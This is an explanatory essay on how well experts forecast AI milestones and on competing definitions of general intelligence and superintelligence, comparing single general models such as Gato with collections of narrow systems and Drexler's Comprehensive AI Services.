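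Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. AI had not achieved four tasks that experts considered likely: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training, and folding laundry. It had achieved six that they considered less likely, including writing Python, transcribing speech and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

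Part of the delay in games may come from how the forecasts were graded. The experts were forecasting what a rich laboratory could do if it tried, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had announced. A laboratory could quite possibly have built a system that beat everyone at Angry Birds by 2023, but didn't try. By then the companies with the most computing power were using it for language models, which they could sell.

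### The same questions, six years later

The researchers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the new predictions looked much worse. Alexander compared the two panels in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his grading, the 2016 panel's predictions were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside the range the panel was 90% sure of, because machines took longer than that to master Angry Birds. The 2022 panel's predictions were too late for all nine tasks he could grade, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

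Some of those tasks had already been done when the panel answered. The panel expected that in 2027 AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker, eight years after Pluribus, and that in 2025 it would be able to write simple Python algorithms, four years after programs could do so. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things that had already happened. But ChatGPT then completed five more tasks within about three months, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

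Alexander suspects that researchers answer with a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. If "about six years" always sounds reasonable, someone who says it about an event in 2022 will look brilliant if they said it in 2016 and foolish if they said it in 2022. If only the calendar had changed, forecasts based on a fixed view of the world would have kept the same dates and forecasts based on what sounds right would have moved six years later, whereas the median forecast moved three years later.

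The 2016 respondents gave inconsistent answers, which supports his suspicion. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave 122 years. Most people would expect these to be nearly the same event. Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Respondents asked when a computer would have an even chance of composing a Top 40 song typically said within ten years, but those asked for the probability of it happening within ten years typically said 27.5%.

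Expert opinion changed quickly after ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Compared with the year before, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11. The date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The equivalent date for every occupation was much later, 2116.

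### Breaks in the trend, or sudden spending?

A forecast may be wrong because progress suddenly sped up in a way nobody could have foreseen. If so, a graph of programs' strength over time should show a jump.

Computer chess improved without large jumps. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. None equalled ten years, and even the unusual jump in 2008 equalled only four. Anyone who extended this trend in the 1980s or early 1990s could have made a reasonable forecast of when machines would win, though Simon and Newell could not have done so in 1957.

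Go's record is much less precise because its early programs rarely had official ratings. computer-go.info estimates their strength from public games against people, adjusting for handicaps. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals in Taiwan each gave the leading program 11 extra stones. The program beat two of them, so it was probably about 11 grades weaker than they were, at the level of a casual club player.

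Go programs improved over the following years, but from about 2000 to 2006 faster computers hardly helped them. Monte Carlo tree search changed this in 2006, because programmers could divide its random games among many processors. Late in 2014 programmers also began to use neural networks. By January 2016, before most people had heard of AlphaGo, an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server, and Facebook's program had gained two or three grades in a few months.

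AlphaGo was still a big step up from these programs, but DeepMind also put far more people and hardware into it. Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the team, compared with one or two at Facebook. The earlier programs he looked into used at most about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's also used up to 64 graphics processors. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui.

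In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and a single graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. More computing power alone raised its Elo rating from around 2200 on the smallest setup tested to well over 3000 on the largest, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's methods were a smaller advance than its results suggested, and that forecasters should separately track what small and large teams can do. A trend based on hobbyists' programs cannot predict when a company will assign 20 people and a data center to the problem. He added that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same methods might have jumped from amateur to superhuman level on better hardware, which would have been much more surprising.

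He tested his view by making his own forecast the day before the match with Lee Sedol. He extrapolated DeepMind's figures from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes, and got a rating close to Lee's. DeepMind had also had five months to improve the program, so he gave it a very good chance of winning.

The version that beat Ke Jie 14 months later weakens his case somewhat, because it needed only a tenth as much computation to play. DeepMind had therefore improved its methods quickly too, although training the program still took a lot of computing power. Spending probably explains why a machine beat a top Go player in 2016 instead of a few years later, and better methods probably explain why programs that needed much less computation could do so soon afterward.

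Deep Blue fits this reading, since IBM's spending let it win at chess about nine years before personal computers could. Predicting when a machine will win therefore means predicting when someone will pay to build it, and AI researchers may know little about that.

### Mathematics and coding in 2025 and 2026

Companies invested heavily in general-purpose models after 2022, and several forecasts about mathematics proved too pessimistic. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Those scores were high enough for a gold medal, but about a tenth of the human contestants also won gold, so the models' performance was not superhuman.

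Few forecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave it at least 16%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran later that year, AI experts gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other kinds of question, gave it 2.3%. The result favors the forecasters who gave higher probabilities, though one event can't show that 8% was wrong.

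The forecasts for the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, missed by more. In 2016 researchers expected a machine to match the best entrants in about 2050, and the 2022 panel said 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, and the model used much more computation than a student could do by hand. Still, the 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late, while the 2022 forecast was off by only a year or two.

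Some recent forecasts were too cautious, but at least one was too optimistic. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best published score was about 75% that summer and about 81% by November, so progress was fast but slower than predicted.

Forecasts about research mathematics are harder to grade. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would be able to prove theorems good enough for today's top journals by about 2045, and that it would solve famous open problems, such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved problem 728 of the many Paul Erdős left open, more or less on its own.

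One such result did not meet the standard for 2045. The original wording requires a system to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to think of the theorems itself, whereas Erdős had supplied problem number 728. Anyone who grades that forecast will have to decide how many proofs count as routine and how much human help is too much.

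## Why was none of these systems called a superintelligence?

The usual definitions of superintelligence require breadth, so they exclude chess engines and protein predictors, however good they get. The best-known early definition, in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came more than thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It describes a machine that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom later softened "all" to "virtually all domains of interest", so a machine could be weak in a few domains and still qualify. Genewein and colleagues kept "virtually all" but compared the machine with large groups of experts instead of one clever individual.

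A Go program would fail all three definitions even if it played perfectly. But breadth can partly make up for a lack of exceptional skill. Genewein and colleagues think a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, presumably because no person is an expert in everything.

Another suggested test for superintelligence is whether a system does just as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. Chess engines already seem to pass this test at chess, since human advice no longer improves their play. They fall short of superintelligence only because their ability is limited to chess.

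Anyone could define superintelligence as superhuman skill at a single task, and a pocket calculator would then qualify. Definitions that require breadth are useful only if breadth matters for some reason beyond the definition itself.

### What breadth was supposed to bring

One reason is that these systems are too narrow to replace people, as a broad enough machine could. Bostrom noted that bats, calculators and chess programs already beat us at narrow tasks, but he wrote that some profound issues arise only with machines that can "substitute for humans across the board" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

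Deep Blue could substitute for a chess player during a game, but it couldn't do a chess teacher's job. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. AlphaZero could replace a player at three games, but it couldn't explain its moves either.

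A second reason is that a general intelligence could learn tasks nobody had prepared it for. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

AlphaZero is a harder case. Its training method might well have produced a superhuman player of a modified version of chess within hours, long before Kasparov had adjusted. But somebody would have had to program the new rules and restart the training.

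Genewein and colleagues argue that a theoretical ideal learner should be compared with a learning method rather than a finished model. By that standard, AlphaZero deserves some credit for generality, although it could learn only problems whose rules a computer could simulate exactly. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet knew of no use for it outside board games. DeepMind found one in 2022 by turning the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game that a version of AlphaZero could play.

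Good gave a third reason. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

Deep Blue could not help design its successor. AlphaZero improved through self-play, but only by adjusting the numbers in its network. It could not make the kind of improvement I. J. Good had in mind, such as rewriting its search method or designing a faster chip.

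Good's argument requires breadth only if designing AI takes many different abilities, though. A machine that was superhuman at designing AI and hopeless at everything else could still start an intelligence explosion. A definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains may therefore be too strict for someone worried about runaway improvement.

### A score over every possible task

Legg and Hutter tried to express breadth as a formula. They imagine an agent, which could be a person or a program, interacting with an environment, which could be a maze, a chess opponent or a coin-guessing game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is

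Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

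If the shortest program for chess against a strong opponent is 1,000 bits long, its weight is 2^(-1000), or about 1 in 10^301, and even perfect chess can't add more than that to a score. If a game that rewards the player for alternating between two buttons can be described in 20 bits, its weight is about one in a million, so learning it adds vastly more to the score than mastering chess.

Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue scores lower on their measure of intelligence than a crude program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time. Deep Blue scores lower because it does well in only one environment, while the program learns a little in many. AlphaZero's three networks would together do well in three, which would barely change their total score.

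One skill would count for little in almost any broad average. On a test that gave equal weight to a thousand tasks, perfect chess would add a thousandth of the maximum score. Legg and Hutter's measure gives any one complex task far less weight than that. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. This may be an overstatement, because complex environments are so numerous that their tiny weights add up, but any particular complicated task, including surgery, still counts for almost nothing.

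Legg and Hutter admit they don't know how well a person would score, and suggest that some learning programs might score nearly as well. Their formula gives a clear reason to say Deep Blue lacks general intelligence, but nobody could use it to show that a machine had surpassed people.

The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of ½ and all other environments together could have at most ½. Deep Blue would then score close to half the maximum or more.

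Ignoring small differences can't fix this problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any computable strategy, some choice of language will bring its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the measure Hutter had helped create is "entirely subjective". A language with a special command for chess is obviously contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected simple languages to rank highly intelligent machines in much the same way. But researchers haven't agreed on which language is natural.

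### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can increase a system's skill at a task by giving it knowledge or training data. IBM's team put chess knowledge into Deep Blue, while OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match AlphaZero's practice at chess.

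Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one on its list and copies the action. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike the situations on its list.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it learns a wider range of unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less practice, especially if the tasks differ a lot from what it has seen. Two programs with the same Elo rating could then differ greatly in intelligence. He created the ARC-AGI puzzles, which OpenAI's o3 later attempted, to test this ability. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that he thinks nearly everyone shares, such as what an object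 is.

Legg and Hutter say that efficiency should not be part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They mean efficient use of computing resources, while Chollet is mainly concerned with how much knowledge and practice a system needs. Their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, so AlphaZero's millions of games count against it under both approaches.

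Chollet's definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the ARC-AGI puzzles may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle.

Chollet's definition also doesn't fit well with the idea of superintelligence. A machine that learned very slowly but had already mastered every job could replace everyone and design its successors. It would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but it might not be very intelligent by Chollet's. Deep Blue doesn't meet the standard of either definition.

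### Did the standards move?

Some AI researchers consider this an excuse. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking". John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, reputedly joked that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore.

The complaint that the standard keeps changing is fair about the word "AI". In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Deep Blue fits this definition, yet its team manager said the project was "not AI". But the standard for superintelligence didn't change, since Good had already required superiority at every intellectual activity when computers still played chess badly.

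People changed their view of how much chess could prove. In 1973 Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, as psychologists had found by studying human players. According to Chollet, researchers assumed that a machine would need these general abilities too.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter made explicit the assumption that beating everyone at chess would take general intelligence. He guessed that no program that only played chess would manage it. The programs that succeeded would be "programs of general intelligence", and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

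After Deep Blue, people could no longer treat championship chess as proof of general intelligence. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as later saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He went on to ask whether we could learn anything from the machine about how people play, which had been his interest all along. In 2014 he told a meeting at Google that he had been "dead wrong". His "so what?" seems to support the cynical view that people downgraded chess to protect their own status, but the cynical view fits less well with his question and his admission.

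The more charitable reading is that Deep Blue corrected a false belief. Hofstadter had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could beat the world champion but did nothing except play chess, so people had to either give up the prediction or credit the machine with general intelligence, which nothing else about it suggested. Davis called the prediction "thoroughly disproved" even before Deep Blue won a match, because the machine could already beat almost anyone.

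Chollet explains how people came to mistake a machine's skill at chess for a sign of general intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could probably have learned many other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person. It is much weaker evidence in a machine, which can reach the same skill in other ways, such as very fast search.

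For chess, the charitable reading is better supported. Hofstadter stated in print, 18 years before Deep Blue's match, that playing chess at that level would require general intelligence, and the match refuted this. People may also have been relieved to find that it didn't, but their relief doesn't make the finding false.

The same defense won't work for every future success, because anyone can decide afterward that a task never required intelligence. Critics are more believable if they say in advance what would count as intelligence. Chollet did so in 2019, when he wrote that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

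Davis thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper level. He argued that Kasparov won the 1996 match because he could step back from the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. Deep Blue won the following year, so chess soon stopped being a good example. Kellin Pelrine's wins against KataGo are a better example, although a computer program had first found the weakness he exploited.

### Is there a single scale?

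People usually picture progress from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence as a line. Bostrom described a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, matches all of humanity combined and then keeps rising.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on an objection by Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, who calls machines with uneven abilities, such as chatbots, "savant" systems. To match an ordinary person's abilities, a chatbot would have to get better at some things and worse at others. Schneider warns that superintelligence could surprise us if we don't expect it until a machine behaves just like us.

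Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that nobody can rank such systems without making arbitrary choices. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, so somebody has to decide how to group them and how much each counts.

| | Language | Vision | Average with 70% on language | Average with 70% on vision |
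|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 | 69 | 41 |
| System B | 40 | 60 | 46 | 54 |

A is ahead if language matters more, and B is ahead if vision does. Neither weighting is incorrect. Leike and Hutter's result about programming languages is a mathematical version of the same problem.

Nobody can sensibly rank squirrels, parrots and octopuses from least to most intelligent. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly points out that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He adds that we don't call Google a superhuman AI, despite its enormous memory, because we do many other things better.

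Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that one absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, shows only that a machine has a blind spot, much as optical illusions do in people. If intelligence were a single quantity, such a mistake would show that the machine was nowhere near our level. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model can cope with ordinary life, even if such scores predict other abilities in people. They would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, partly because human intelligence has gaps too.

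The best defense of the categories is that they don't need a single score. If a third system scored 95 at both language and vision, it would beat A and B whatever the weights. Good's definition works this way because it requires a machine to beat people at every activity, compared one at a time. Bostrom's "virtually all" leaves a little room for argument, since someone might care a lot about one of the exceptions.

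Deep Blue beats people at chess but loses to them at nearly everything else, so it clearly ranks below them unless chess gets almost all the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

Genewein and colleagues defend the scale similarly. They don't apply Legg and Hutter's formula literally, and they allow that someone could limit it to tasks of current or future human interest. They also expect real systems to have jagged profiles. Limiting the tasks this way makes people the reference point again, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider unprincipled, but someone who wants to know whether machines could replace people has a good reason to test them on what people do.

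Researchers can also test agents on a sample of tasks instead of all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) does this for Legg and Hutter's formula, and its rankings of simple learning programs are sensible.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine will ever win nearly every comparison with people. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines and brains work differently, so they think savant systems are much more likely than a true superintelligence. This is a prediction about technology, and it could be right even if the definition of superintelligence is clear.

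Their argument is strongest for systems between these extremes, which do better than people on many tasks and worse on many others. A single score tells us much about such systems only if their abilities tend to rise and fall together, and researchers have to measure whether they do.

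## Is one model with many superhuman skills different from a collection of narrow systems?

A switchboard could connect a thousand narrow systems, each better than any person at one task, and send each request to the right one. Stockfish would get the chess positions and AlphaFold would get the protein sequences. If a single model scored exactly as well on all thousand tasks, someone who only ever asked for those tasks couldn't tell whether the model or the switchboard was answering.

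Suppose a general-purpose model and a collection of narrow systems like Deep Blue have the same superhuman scores on a thousand separate tasks. If they don't differ in some other way, the model is just a more convenient package. The obvious places to look for a difference are new tasks, problems that need several skills at once, training, and the work needed to add another task.

A single model with many superhuman skills may be no different from a collection of narrow systems. A programmer could put a thousand separate networks in one file, add a small component that chooses which one to use, and call the result a single model.

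### A task nobody planned for

The switchboard has no system for task 1,001, so it can only send the request to whichever system seems closest. If the task is a new board game, that might be a chess engine, which can't play it. A single model may have learned skills from its thousand tasks, such as following written rules, that let it make a reasonable attempt.

To test whether one model with many skills differs from a collection of narrow systems, someone could invent tasks after both are finished, so that no developer could have prepared for them. The model and the collection would each get a page of instructions and no further training.

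It's hard to know whether a task is really new. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes hundreds of obscure board games, so a model may do well at a new game only because it resembles an old one. Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, that bigger models have only produced "broader narrow intelligence". They cover more tasks, but their structure stays fixed and people still have to write prompts for them or retrain them. Kriuk points out that a huge language model doesn't turn into a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a problem calls for one. But a model that can program could write the decision tree and run it.

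The worry about familiar tasks is more serious. Testers can reduce it by making the tasks steadily less familiar and measuring how fast the scores fall. The switchboard's scores should collapse almost at once.

### A problem that needs two skills

A single model might combine skills it already has, while a collection of narrow systems that sends each request to just one of them would need another system for every combination people wanted. A thousand skills can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

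A language model that calls a chess engine is somewhere between one model with many superhuman skills and a collection of narrow systems. Together they play chess far better than any person, and they can also answer "What is checkmate?", which Deep Blue could not. But the language model itself isn't superhuman at chess, just as a person using Stockfish on their phone isn't.

Suppose a teacher asks a language model connected to a chess engine for a strong move that a beginner will understand. The engine ranks moves by strength, not by how clear they are to beginners. The language model can take the engine's five best moves and choose the easiest to explain, but it will miss the ideal move for the lesson if that move is twelfth on the engine's list. The engine also gives no reasons for its scores, so the language model may produce an explanation that has little to do with why the move is good.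 A single network that had learned both chess and teaching might search for teachable moves from the start, though it might also keep the two skills separate.

A fair test would use problems that combine two tasks on which the single model and the collection of narrow systems score equally. If a system gets each part right 90% of the time, and the parts are independent, it should solve 81% of the combined problems. A much lower score would mean that it has trouble combining the skills.

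The strongest objection is that a better switchboard could divide the problem and send the pieces to different systems. Companies divide work among people in the same way, and no employee of an aircraft manufacturer could build an airliner alone. But somebody at the company has to work out what the pieces are, and the switchboard would have to do the same.

### Does learning one task help with another?

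Systems trained separately can't benefit from one another's training, but a single network trained on many tasks might get better at one by practicing the others. Its skills would then be connected, unlike those of a collection of narrow systems. Researchers can test this by training a network on one task with and without training on the others, then comparing its performance on that task.

AlphaZero used one method but a separate network for each game, so we can't use it to answer this question. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

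Gato turns all of these tasks into sequences of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Each of 32,000 word fragments has its own number, and so does each button on a game controller. A continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, is rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Images are split into small squares. The network then learns to predict the next piece of text or the next action from what came before. Operators usually indicate which task they want by giving it part of a successful attempt to start from.

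Most of Gato's training data for games and robots came from specialist programs, which it learned to copy. Reed and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0% is random behavior and 100% is the specialist's performance. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so in 44.

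Sharing one network among hundreds of tasks therefore seems to have made Gato much worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues think a larger version would do better. They had kept Gato small, at about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, so that it could control a robot in real time. *RoboCat* (2023), on a later system for robot arms, also found that a generalist needs enough capacity to do well on many tasks, at least the harder simulated ones.

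To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data. They trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the remaining data, then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of a removed task. The table compares the results with those of a network trained only on the demonstrations.

| Missing task | Training on everything else | Training on similar tasks only | Training on text and images only |
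|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a simulated cart | Best | Second best | No help |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best, by less | Second best | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than similar tasks only | Close to the maximum score | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

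Earlier training helped with three of the four tasks, mostly when it included something similar. Reed and colleagues suggest that training on photographs helped with the apple game because its images look fairly natural, while the boxing game looks like nothing else in the data.

The largest benefit came in a test on a real robot. Gato had only seen robots stack a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's extra training also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may have helped, and the two tasks were similar enough that practice at one was good preparation for the other.

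Gato still had to be retrained for each new task. Reed and colleagues wanted it to learn from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could only process 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. So although Gato was a single network with hundreds of skills, it fits the definition of a narrow system fairly well, with an unusually large but fixed family of tasks.

Past transfer can still matter once a system is finished, because it can make future learning easier. Apart from that, if two finished systems can do the same things, their users seem to have no reason to care how each one learned.

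### The price of the next task

Suppose every task requires some general groundwork, such as learning to read, at a cost of S, and some specific training at a cost of c. The cost of N tasks is then

separate systems: N × (S + c)

one model: S + N × c

Suppose each task requires $90 million of work that is common to all the tasks and $10 million of work specific to that task. A thousand separate systems would cost $100 billion because each repeats the common work, while one model would cost about $10 billion because it does that work once. Adding another task would cost $100 million with a separate system and $10 million with the one model. If the tasks have nothing in common, the single model has no cost advantage.

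Researchers could test whether a system reuses what it learned from earlier tasks by recording how much data and computing power it needs to reach a given score on each new one. If it does, it should need less of both as it learns more tasks. Gato provides a little evidence, since its larger versions needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new block shapes.

A developer building a collection of narrow systems can also save money by copying an existing system and retraining each copy for a different task. Developers already make many specialized products this way from one large language model. The saving comes from reusing the original training, so it doesn't depend on whether the finished skills are in one model or a thousand. Separate systems also have the advantage that adding one can't damage the others, while training a network on a new task can make it worse at old ones.

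### When the router is intelligent

A program that routes problems to narrow systems is no longer simple if it also divides those problems into parts and has new systems built when it needs them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed something like this as a route to general AI. In his view, a large enough set of specialized services could supply general intelligence even if no single service had it. Some of the services would build others, since developing AI systems is itself a task. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, and in a talk at EA Global (2018) he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

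Drexler pictures AI services as tiles covering a space in which similar tasks lie close together, with broader services as larger tiles. A request goes to the nearest tile, and software can already search more than ten million items for close matches in milliseconds. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more resource-intensive service builds a system to fill it.

His main argument is that specialization works. A chemical company needs both chemists and accountants, but the two jobs share little knowledge, so merging them would bring little benefit. He also points to a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of these experts, which came to specialize without anyone assigning them roles. The line between one model and a collection therefore isn't sharp, since a single model can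 contain many specialized parts. But the parts of that network were trained together, while Stockfish and AlphaFold were trained separately.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo partly agrees. In *Comments on CAIS*, he expects services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system is superhuman at nearly everything. But he doubts that complex tasks divide so neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's theory in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He adds that if many services need the same abilities, putting those abilities in one system would be more efficient.

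Ngo also thinks that whatever combines the services to handle new tasks will need a broad understanding of the world. Wei Dai made a similar point in the discussion below Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Dai asked how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be, since there are few past cases to learn from and new technologies create new situations. A general-purpose reasoner might manage this but could also replace many of the narrow services.

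Drexler could answer that the coordinator would itself consist of narrower services, as he expects high-level development services to work by delegating. The practical question is then whether such a collection of services can compete with a system that learns the whole job at once. Shah expected the collection to lose, because in fields such as computer vision, networks that learned a complete task had done better than systems people assembled from parts.

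Events since 2019 partly support both sides. Developers mostly train one large model on varied data and then adapt it, instead of building a new system for every task, which supports Ngo and Shah. They also connect these models to calculators, search engines and other programs, which is closer to what Drexler described.

A collection of narrow systems with a good enough router could pass every test here. It would then be odd to call the whole system narrow because its parts are, just as we don't call a company narrow because each employee has one job. With Deep Blue and AlphaFold, people did the routing by deciding which problems to give the machine and what to do with the answers. The important change comes when a machine can make those decisions too, whether it uses one network or many.

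### Are people specialists too?

All of this assumes that people are general and chess engines are not. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) disputes that people are general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta, is one of its four writers. The paper argues that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't perceive what we are unable to do.

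Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen. He may be the best human chess player ever, yet a programmer can fairly easily write a program that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because people in general are bad at it and even the most talented person can't adapt to it very well with a lifetime of practice.

They also argue that AGI is a poor research goal, because definitions that cover every computable task require something impossible, and definitions based on what people can do aren't really general. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't, though they don't define "useful". They measure success by how quickly the system learns.

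Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results to come from specialized AI systems. Living things face trade-offs, because a trait that helps in one environment often hurts in another, and markets eliminate firms that are slightly too bad at everything. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and they think it highly unlikely that a machine that folded both proteins and laundry would beat specialized systems at either. For jobs that need several skills, they would connect specialized systems.

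On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun argued that human intelligence is not general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, theoretical computers that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, he said, such a system could in principle learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

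Hassabis was defending the idea of general intelligence, not claiming that anyone had built it. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported him saying current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it's far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if they are, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

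Both sides rely on arguments that apply to machines as well as people. One side argues that people are general because they could run any program if they had unlimited time and memory, but so could a home computer from 1985, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The other side argues that people are narrow because they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible rules. There are 2^1,048,576 different rules for turning 20 yes-or-no answers into one more, and nearly all of them are patternless lists that take about a million bits to write down. Any machine of reasonable size can handle only a tiny fraction of these rules, so this argument can't show that people in particular are narrow.

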